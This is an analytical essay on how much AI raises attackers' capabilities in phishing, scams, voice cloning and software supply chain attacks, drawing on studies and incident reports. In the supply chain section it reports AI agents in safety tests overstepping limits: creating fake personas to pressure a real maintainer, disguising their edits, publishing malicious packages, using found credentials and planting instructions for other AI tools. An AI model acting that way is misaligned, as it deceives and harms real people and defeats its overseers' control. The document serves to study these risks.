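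For the same reason, most criminals without AI would have sent everybody the same email instead of writing 1,000 tailored ones. Among people with public information, Czybik's generic messages would get 50 to 60 clicks per thousand for almost nothing. So AI more realistically gives such a criminal 40 to 50 extra clicks for $30, which is still cheap at well under a dollar each.

The example also leaves out the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. If the attacker pays that for a single campaign of 1,000 emails, each click on an AI-written email costs about $160, and writing by hand is cheaper. AI becomes cheaper at around 4,000 recipients. That threshold may be lower, since Czybik and colleagues call their software straightforward to build, and an attacker who buys or copies a finished tool avoids most of the cost.

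Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This seems too high for a case like their own experiment. They count half an hour of labour for every copy of the human experts' email, although the experts wrote it once for 24 people. In the version with US wages and a middling payoff rate, the experts lose $31 an hour and fully automated AI earns $66. If the half hour is spread over the 24 recipients, the experts earn about $48 an hour instead. The researchers point out that a shared email works only if the recipients have a lot in common, so their estimate is more reasonable for a mixed list of targets.

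### From a click to a break-in

A click shows only that somebody opened a page. To do harm, the attacker usually needs the person to type in a password, run a file or approve a payment. He may then have to get past a second login step, and must use his access before anyone notices. Neither of the two main experiments measured these later steps, because their links led to an explanation or a survey.

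Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payout, so they borrowed conversion rates from marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At those rates, the 100 AI clicks in the example would produce between 0.6 and 7.9 victims. If each victim yields $136, as the researchers assume, the attacker would spend $30 and take in between $82 and $1,070. From the 242 clicks on handwritten messages, he would take in at most $2,600 and spend $10,000 on labour. Writing by hand makes sense only for victims worth far more than $136, such as a finance department that can transfer a large sum.

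Nobody knows whether phishing resembles marketing in this respect. Some clicks are also probably more likely than others to lead to a stolen password. Someone who clicks on a password-reset notice already expects to enter a password on the next page, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation may just be curious, and may become suspicious if the page asks for a university login. If so, the AI's lead in clicks at TU Braunschweig would overstate its lead in stolen passwords.

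Security professionals disagree about which phishing metrics to track. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers the case, based on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, for measuring leaked credentials and reports to the security team as well as clicks. John Wilson of the security company Fortra defends the click rate in Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026). He agrees that a submitted password is the worst outcome of ordinary credential phishing, but points out that a single click can infect a computer with malware. Some attacks do work this way, but only if the victim's software has a suitable weakness, however persuasive the email is.

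An attacker who wants to get into a company needs only one employee to fall for it, and this changes what a higher click rate is worth. Suppose that 2.35% of clicks give him a foothold and that employees react independently of each other. His chance of at least one success is then:

| Message (click rate) | 100 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Generic (3.9%) | 9% | 60% |
| Personalised by AI (10.0%) | 21% | 90% |
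| Personalised by hand (24.2%) | 43% | over 99% |

AI more than doubles the attacker's chance of success at the small company but raises it by only half at the large one, where the generic email would probably have worked anyway.

The table doesn't show how many recipients reported the message. In Fortra's data on 13.9 million simulated messages, about one in ten did. If 1,000 employees at a company received a message, that would mean around 100 reports, and a single early one can be enough for the security team to delete the email from every inbox. Personalisation may weaken this protection. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants chose to report about a quarter of the least personalised emails but only about a sixth of the most personalised. They more often chose to click on the most personalised emails or to delete them without reporting them, and deleting an email protects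 only the person who deletes it.

Click rates also exclude frauds that don't use a link. In business email compromise, the victim may only need to answer a message and change a supplier's bank details. Ines gave up her password after a week of correspondence, and counting clicks on a first email doesn't measure how well an AI would have sustained that exchange.

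## What changes when AI holds the conversation, by text, voice or video?

Ines's attacker spent a week writing to her. His first email only had to get a reply. After that, she could ask what the foundation had funded before or why it had picked her, and one bad answer might have ended the attempt. Frauds that take large sums often involve a long exchange like this, because people with a lot to lose ask questions before they pay. A clerk who receives new bank details for a supplier wants to know why they changed, and an investor wants to withdraw some money before he puts in more. The attacker has to answer in the right language and stay in character, and one person can keep up only so many of these conversations. An AI that can hold the conversation could therefore help attackers more than one that writes a better first email.

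### Who does the work in a scam

Romance-baiting shows how much labour it can take to hold a conversation with a victim. A scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with trafficked workers. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders: 115 low-level scammers and 30 managers, money launderers and other specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked from scripts to find victims and build their trust. The other 13% managed the operation, ran the technology, laundered the money and took over each victim when it was time to get their money.

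AI is already part of the work of the 87%. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about it, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to draft replies to victims' messages, to make their English sound like a wealthy professional's, and to translate their messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish. They used face-swapping software to get through the short video calls that victims ask for as proof. AI was thus replacing translators, impersonators and some of the operators' writing. Conversations without an operator had been run only in small trials. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

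However well AI holds a conversation, the groups still need accounts to receive the money and people to launder it, and a fraudster who targets a company still needs somebody there who can release a payment. Insiders said the most skilled staff handle the final extraction, because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. This limits the volume uplift. If AI let a compound court ten times as many people but the same few senior staff had to finish every fraud, they couldn't get to most of the extra victims. The group could pick the richest from the larger pool, which would be a form of target uplift, but it wouldn't take ten times as much money unless it found more people to do the extraction.

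### A week of texting with a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build the trust itself. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person. The other was an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers didn't know an AI was involved. The agent broke its replies into short messages, added typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the humans persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partner.

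With 22 volunteers, those percentages mean that ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Because everyone had both kinds of partner, the difference passes the usual test of statistical significance only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, with the humans recommending a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some people will want only one of them.

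The choice of human partners matters more, because they were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal working day. Real scam workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI and praised it as a good listener, so much of its lead may have come from effort. An AI doesn't get bored, which would be useful in a scam, but its lead would probably be smaller over people who are forced to seem interested. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week. Nearly all of the few volunteers who became suspicious accepted the AI's excuses. However, the researchers had asked the volunteers to keep talking, whereas a stranger who gets a "wrong number" text can ignore it.

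Researchers can run far more conversations if a second model plays the victim. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) takes this approach and bases many of its scenarios on cases from China's Ministry of Public Security. It acknowledges the main weakness, that real people have emotions and outside knowledge and can act outside the chat. A simulated victim has no savings to lose and can't call a relative for advice, so its compliance is weak evidence of how people would respond.

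### Does winning an argument predict success at fraud?

Researchers have run much larger experiments on open persuasion, where the persuader argues for a policy or a charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again.

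The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly at most, and the AI was still more persuasive.

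In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the unrelated chat, while professional canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective (an earlier version of the paper said nearly three times). This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain. Most of it came from donors giving more, since the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. The canvassers also had to type, which most of them don't normally do in their work.

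Some of this should carry over to fraud, because the participants were dealing with strangers and false claims worked on them about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants felt lied to.

But the AI's lead over the champions depended on long, near-instant replies, which a fraudster often can't use. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An AI posing as a person has to accept roughly those limits or it will give itself away, and Gressel's agent kept most messages to between 10 and 30 words. Matching champions would still be a large improvement for most scammers. At human speed the AI moved opinion by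 about 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, and scam workers are presumably more like those recruits than like champion debaters.

The low stakes are a bigger obstacle to applying these results. The participants had signed up to talk and were paid to stay. They risked at most £1, which they had just been given, and it would go to a charity they had probably heard of. A fraud victim risks savings or a job and can break off to call the bank. Many frauds also depend very little on argument. An employee follows the finance director's instructions because of who the director is, so a fraudster who can pass for the director needs few facts. Success at open persuasion is therefore probably a fair guide to investment scams and fake charities, where a stranger has to persuade the victim. But it is a poor guide to impersonation, where the attacker exploits the victim's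 existing trust in someone else.

### AI on the telephone

A phone call gives the victim less time to think than a text does, but each call used to occupy a human caller. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of an automated caller for voice phishing, or "vishing". The caller combined GPT-4 Turbo with speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a phone line. In the test, 240 people played a secretary at an invented company, with a sheet of company information, some of it confidential. Each person took three calls, and in one of them the AI tried to get the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number.

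The AI succeeded with 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told people beforehand. Of the 60 told only to act professionally, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of the 60 told that the company had already suffered such attacks and that they were responsible for protecting its information. Of the 116 people who didn't give the information away, 48 never refused outright but offered to transfer the call or asked for an email, which made the AI hang up.

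These rates don't measure uplift, because no human made the same calls. They are also probably higher than they would be in real workplaces, because the secretaries were giving away invented secrets and had been asked to help callers. The cost figures are more informative. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that a successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the victims had been warned. That works out at just under $0.40 per call, which a human taking five minutes per call would match at a wage of about $4.60 an hour. So even in 2024, an AI caller was cheaper than a fraudster who expected American wages, but not clearly cheaper than forced labour. This fits what the insiders said about text scams.

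A newer study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), does compare AI with humans. It presented recordings or transcripts of scam calls to 4,100 American adults. Its main result is the title of a summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, which adds that several of the models would already be profitable. If AI only matches human callers, it helps attackers by letting them make more calls. The participants weren't on a live call, though, so the study can't show how well an AI copes with a victim who interrupts or argues.

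The same study casts doubt on the usual advice to listen for signs of a machine. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not people thought they were hearing an AI. This is plausible because many legitimate companies now use automated callers, so noticing one doesn't prove that the call is a fraud.

### Recognising a cloned voice

Whether the victim recognises the voice matters more when the caller claims to be somebody they know. Cloning software needs a sample of that person's speech, which often comes from videos on social media, according to the US Senate Aging Committee (2026). In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a clone and a real recording were the same person about 80% of the time, and they recognised AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. Clones were less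 convincing in *VIPBench* (2026), a test with 1,290 listeners, but they still passed for their source speaker more than half the time (about 59%).

The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, who heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real. They caught 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial software, but they also judged 35.9% of the real clips to be fake. At that rate, anyone who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would cut off more than a third of genuine callers. In a similar game in 2021, players misjudged only 27.3% of the real clips and were about as good at catching fakes. People seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real voices from fake ones.

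Players of the game knew that about half the clips were fake. Real victims should do worse, because someone who answers a call that seems to be from his daughter isn't expecting a fake. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real scam by using the opening lines of scam calls, and its 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the human clips came from two people reading scripts with the "ums" written in, and may well have sounded artificial. Practice may not help much. Players in the game improved by a few points over their first 20 or so rounds, when they learned the answer after every clip, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their judgments.

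Most of these experiments don't test the situation people fear, a call in the voice of someone close to them. A listener who knows the voice well may notice more but may also be less on guard, especially if the call seems to come from that person's number. *It Really Worked!* recreated this situation with seven pairs of relatives or friends. A study of fourteen people can show how such a call feels, but is far too small to estimate how often one would succeed.

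### Did the real frauds need AI?

In the most famous case of video impersonation, fraudsters stole about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. Müller and Choong cite the case as an example of the threat. According to Hong Kong police, a finance employee received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. But the employee then joined a video conference with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public recordings. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, so there is good evidence that they used AI.

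The fraud seems to have succeeded because the call overcame the employee's doubts about the message. Video impersonation is older than this technology, though. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli over a fraud in which his gang posed as France's defence minister, sometimes on Skype with a silicone mask, and took about €55 million. A mask can pass for one man on a bad connection, but a whole meeting of familiar colleagues would be very hard to fake that way, so AI probably made this version of the fraud practical. The fraudsters still needed the five accounts and an employee who could send that much money on the basis of a call.

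AI was clearly unnecessary for the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities and send their wages home to the state. The US Justice Department prosecuted Christina Chapman, who kept company laptops running at her home in Arizona so that workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. The scheme reached more than 300 companies between 2020 and 2023 and brought in over $17 million, and most of that period came before ChatGPT was released. AI may have changed who can do the work. Anthropic reported in August 2025, based on what it had seen on its own service, that operators who couldn't write basic code or professional English without help were using Claude to get through interviews and then do the job. If so, North Korea can fill such jobs with people it hasn't spent years training. They still need a stolen identity, a way to receive their pay and somebody like Chapman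 to look after the laptops.

North Korean groups also pose as recruiters, a trick older than chatbots. The axios attack of March 2026 is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the attackers used AI to make the fake founder's likeness. They were patient in building the deception, so a copied photograph might have been enough.

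## Which steps of a supply chain attack can AI make easier?

Whoever deceived the maintainer of axios wanted control of a package that other people install. Deceiving him was one step of the attack, and AI might also help with the rest. A supply chain attack on software has roughly five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a component that many people, or the right people, depend on.
2. He wins the maintainer's trust or steals her credentials.
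3. He inserts a harmful change and keeps others from noticing it.
4. He releases a version that contains the change.
5. The release reaches the people he is after, and he uses it before somebody removes it.

Some attackers skip the maintainer and publish their own package, hoping people will install it by mistake. Winning a maintainer's trust is much slower. The attack on XZ Utils, which began before AI agents could do this kind of work, took more than two years.

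### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is free compression software that nearly every Linux system includes. In 2021 a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it alone and unpaid. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed the attack on XZ Utils from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. In the spring of 2022, two strangers called Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied in June that he had long-term mental health problems, that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar and Ens left almost no trace anywhere else, so most people who have studied the case think the attackers invented them to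 pressure Collin, though nobody has proved it.

By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. Tan published a first release in March 2023, about 17 months after that first email. Almost another year of mostly ordinary maintenance followed. The hidden code was added on 23 February 2024, disguised as test data, and Tan released a version containing it the next day. The code would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on an affected server without a password. Tan and another unknown contributor then urged Linux distributions, the projects that assemble complete Linux systems, to adopt the new version.

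Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the hidden code by accident. While running speed tests, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks before. He traced the slow logins and the errors to XZ and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. By then the code was in test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major distributions, and in a few systems that adopt new software quickly. It hadn't reached the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has identified the attackers, and there are no known victims.

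Most of those 28 months went on polite emails, useful contributions and waiting. Any competent programmer with enough patience could have done much of this, but few people could have written hidden code that got past Collin and the distributions.

### Agents that attacked without being asked

In 2026, AI agents attempted several of these steps during safety tests, although nobody had told them to attack a software project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having agents break into simulated networks. In July it ran two of these exercises a total of 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking (cyber classifiers).

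AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Most were part of one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

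The exercise partly explains the behaviour. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. However, OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI couldn't establish how far the agent recognised that the people were real.

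AISI then tested for this behaviour in a simulation, where no real maintainer could be affected, and published the results on 28 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with its classifiers off, completed an unrequested supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

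The simulated attacks resembled the one on XZ. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how Astra chose a piece of software, made harmless contributions to it and used fake personas to vouch for itself, until the simulated reviewer approved the malicious code. Astra may well have learned this approach from the many published accounts of the XZ attack. Human attackers can read those accounts too, so Astra would mainly help them by carrying out the plan.

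*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate incident, which Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In one run, Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company and had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The fictional company's documents told new developers to install a package that didn't exist on the PyPI registry. Mythos 5 published malicious code under that name. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

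In a reassessment that September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems reached in that hour belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the package reached no ordinary developers. The break-in at the security company was real, though, and happened because its scanner exposed working credentials.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the model had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable given its instructions. By September it had concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards that conclusion about the internet. In reruns, Mythos 5 abandoned the upload to the real registry only when given unambiguous evidence that the systems were real.

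### How much would this help a human attacker?

The rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, a factor of about 4.6, compares one model with another, so it isn't uplift. AISI hasn't run an experiment on uplift for supply chain attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI also didn't measure help to human attackers in its most demanding test of network break-ins.

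The 29.2% also combines how often Astra started an attack nobody had asked for with how often it finished one it had started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Astra started an attack in 40% of runs and finished 73% of those. If Sol also started one in 40% of runs, it finished only 16% of them, and Astra would be much more capable. But if Sol started one in just 9% of runs, it finished about 70% of them, and the main difference would be that Astra starts attacks more often. That helps a human attacker much less than greater capability does, because he can ask for the attack.

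This may also explain why AISI's results appear to contradict OpenAI's report that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra could overstep less often than Sol in everyday work and still complete more attacks in AISI's simulation, either because it is more capable or because the simulated situation makes overstepping unusually likely. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings.

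The rate could be higher than 29.2% for someone who wants to attack, because they would ask for the attack in every run and could correct the agent when it got stuck. But the agent in AISI's simulation had to deceive only a simulated reviewer, who had no reputation to lose and no colleagues to ask. In the July incident, the maintainer was a real person and refused. Although this is a single case, it is a reason not to treat the simulated rate as a forecast for real projects.

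The classifiers were off in all of these tests, but ordinary users of the same models have to get past them. An attacker could avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and running it without supervision. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, tests with the classifiers off give some idea of what attackers will be able to run privately within a year. However, AISI measured the gap on general cyber tasks, so open-weight models might be further behind at deceiving maintainers.

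This evidence doesn't show how many people will attempt supply chain attacks. The agents attacked because researchers had set them a hard exercise and paid for the computing. A criminal has to choose a supply chain attack over easier ways to make money, and a spy has to find a supplier that can provide access to the target.

### Where the work is

An attacker can choose a component to target without AI, because registries publish download numbers and dependencies that ordinary software can use to rank packages. AI can also read about the people who maintain them. Collin's emails showed that he was overworked and unwell, and a model could search thousands of projects for maintainers in a similar position. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 for each profile in their web experiment, so profiling 1,000 maintainers at that price would cost at most $4,000. But the attacker needs only one suitable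 project, which a person can find with a few days' reading, so AI saves work at this step but does little to improve the attacker's chance of success.

Gaining a maintainer's trust is where AI could save the most labour. Suppose the people behind Jia Tan spent four hours a week on emails and maintenance for 120 weeks, or 480 hours. If an AI did most of this and a person checked its work for half an hour a week, each project would take 60 hours of human work, and 480 hours would cover eight projects. If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting control of releases, the chance of at least one success would rise from 5% to 34%. These numbers are invented, and the 34% holds only if the attempts are independent. In practice, if one attempt were discovered, maintainers of other projects might look harder at unfamiliar contributors.

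AI lets an attacker work on earning the trust of eight projects' maintainers at once, though it doesn't make any of them trust a stranger sooner. Current models can also do the honest work that earns trust, because they write good enough code for small improvements. But the evidence covers much shorter periods than earning trust can take. The agent that Gressel and colleagues tested kept up a false identity for a week, and nobody has published a test that lasted months. The agent in AISI's July incident failed, but it had at most four days and tried to hurry a maintainer who didn't know it, so its failure is poor evidence about an attacker who lets an AI contribute quietly for a year.

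An attacker can avoid most of this wait by stealing the maintainer's credentials, as the axios attackers did. AI helps the attacker deceive the maintainer in the same way it helps with any other deception.

Hiding a harmful change takes skill, and AI might let people who lack that skill do it. The closest evidence is the network test that AISI published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals, at a median cost of $168 per run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A novice who could direct a model like Astra would have technical help that he couldn't have hired for that price.

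But breaking into a network is a different task from fooling a reviewer, and the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Help Net Security, the network had no security staff to respond, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's caution that a real attacker would still have to get in and then avoid or outpace the defenders.

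The direct evidence that AI helps attackers hide malicious changes is weaker. In the July incident, the maintainer recognised the agent's code as malicious, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. Nobody recognised Tan's code as malicious for five weeks, and Freund found it only because it slowed down logins. An attacker with a good model could test for that kind of flaw before release, which might have kept the XZ attack from being discovered. This use of AI is plausible, but no published experiment has measured it. Reviewers can use the same models to look for hidden code, so the net effect could favour either side.

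Releasing the new version is easy for anyone who controls the project, so AI helps little with this step. It can even be harder for an AI agent than for a person. Mythos 5 chose its plan within its first 70 actions but took about 1,400 to publish the package, because it had no email address or phone number to open an account with. A human attacker could have opened the account in minutes. Tests of agents working alone can therefore understate what a person and an agent could do together, since the person can take over where the agent gets stuck.

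How many people a poisoned release reaches depends mostly on whose package it is. Axios usually gets roughly 1.8 million downloads in three hours, which is about how long its poisoned versions stayed up. Many of those downloads would be of older versions, but the potential audience was still huge. Mythos 5's unknown package reached 15 scanners. Better AI wouldn't have led many more people to install it, because nobody outside the fictional company had a reason to. The registry's security systems also removed it within the hour.

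AI could be more useful after a compromised release has spread. An attacker may gain access to thousands of machines, most of them of no use to him. A model can help sort out which ones belong to a valuable target, such as a payments firm, just as it can help search a stolen mail archive.

### Packages that don't exist, and agents that install them

AI tools have also made developers easier to attack, even for attackers who don't use AI. Code written by a model sometimes includes a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible-sounding name. An attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it, and a developer who follows the model's advice will install it. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

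In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

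Many of the mistakes were repeatable, which matters because an attacker has to know an invented name before he can register it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came up every time, and in 39% it never came up again. An attacker could collect the recurring names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

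In 2024, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso tried this by registering an empty, harmless package as "huggingface-cli", a name that models had invented. He counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had put the name in the installation instructions for one of its research projects. But "huggingface-cli" was also a real command, installed by a package with a different name. Some people probably typed it as the package name by mistake, without any help from AI, so the downloads overstate the effect of invented names.

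These models are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer names. Many can also check the registry before they recommend a package. That check catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it, because the package then exists.

The same weakness can exist without any AI error. The name that Mythos 5 registered came from the fictional company's setup instructions, not from a model. Attackers have also long registered misspellings of popular packages to exploit developers' typing mistakes, and names invented by AI models give them more mistakes to exploit.

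AI coding agents, which write and run code on a developer's behalf, make such mistakes more dangerous. A person who copies a model's suggestion may notice an unfamiliar package name or check who published the package. An agent with permission to install software may install the package without anyone reading its name, on a computer that holds the developer's passwords and access keys. If the payments firm's agent installs a package with an invented name, the attacker has reached the firm without writing to Ines.

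Coding agents can also obey hidden instructions, as Ines's assistant did. In the July incident, the agent planted instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI tools would read and follow them. It also sent people messages and files intended to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. AISI found that the most serious attempts failed. How much damage such instructions do depends mainly on what developers allow their agents to do, which developers can change whether or not the attacker uses AI.

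## How much have real attackers gained from AI so far?

Criminals and spies have used AI in real attacks, and a few have let agents run large parts of an operation. The best-supported gains are speed and the ability to go after more targets at once. Stolen credentials and weak release systems are enough to explain the damage from the big attacks on package registries in 2025 and 2026, whether or not the attackers also used AI.

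### How anyone can tell that an attacker used AI

AI companies often have the best evidence because they have records of attackers' prompts and the model's answers. For example, Google's analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check attack code, according to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*. But these companies usually can't see what attackers do next, and they rarely publish enough for outsiders to check their findings.

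The AI account an attacker uses may belong to someone else. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal companies' access to AI models and resell it. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, at one victim's expense. In the AI company's records, an attacker using such a service would look like an ordinary business customer.

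Malware that calls a model while it runs is also clear evidence that its makers used AI. PromptSpy, which infects Android phones, sends the layout of the victim's screen to Gemini and gets back instructions on where to tap. Its makers may not have gained much from this, though. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) quotes the Google analyst John Hultquist as saying that similar malware is "mostly experimental".

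The style of the code is weaker evidence of AI use. In May 2026, Google disclosed that criminals had written a program to exploit a zero-day, a flaw the software's developers don't yet know about, which let them get past the second login step of a popular administration tool. The program had tutorial-like comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw.

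The invented score is good evidence that a model wrote the program, since a person would have had little reason to make one up. But a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google argues that a model helped find the flaw because it was a contradiction in the tool's logic, which models are good at spotting, but people find them too. The attackers would also have needed a valid password for each victim, and Google warned the developers before the planned campaign began.

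Investigators can learn more from the attackers' own messages and files. A Google analyst spent months winning a hacker's trust and got into the private chat of TeamPCP, a criminal group behind many recent package attacks. According to 24tv, a Ukrainian news site relaying a report by Ars Technica, Google also found that the group was trying to use AI to build a way past two-factor login. This may well be the program from May, in which case Google has evidence of AI use beyond the program's style.

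Australian police may have even better evidence. On 26 August 2026 they arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP and seized devices that could show what the men asked a model to do and what they wrote themselves. The police were still examining the data when they announced the arrests. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that one of the men is charged with failing to hand over his passwords.

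Clues that attackers can fake are very weak evidence that they used AI. In one attack, TeamPCP's malware could save stolen data on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under an author name that began with "claude", but anyone can use such a name.

### Worms, stolen tokens and weak pipelines

The clearest evidence of AI use in a package attack dates from August 2025, when attackers poisoned Nx, a tool that JavaScript developers use to build software. Their code looked for AI assistants on the developer's machine and prompted them to search it for passwords and keys. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes this as an attempt to scale the attack with generative AI. The prompt is visible in the malicious code, so there is no doubt that the attackers used AI. It is less clear that AI helped them, because password-stealing programs have long searched the places where developers usually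 keep their keys.

Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), followed in September. It stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages, reaching more than 180 on npm. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, assessed with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write one of the worm's scripts, based on the comments and emoji in it. Even if Unit 42 is right, a competent programmer could have written the script by hand, and the worm would have spread just as far.

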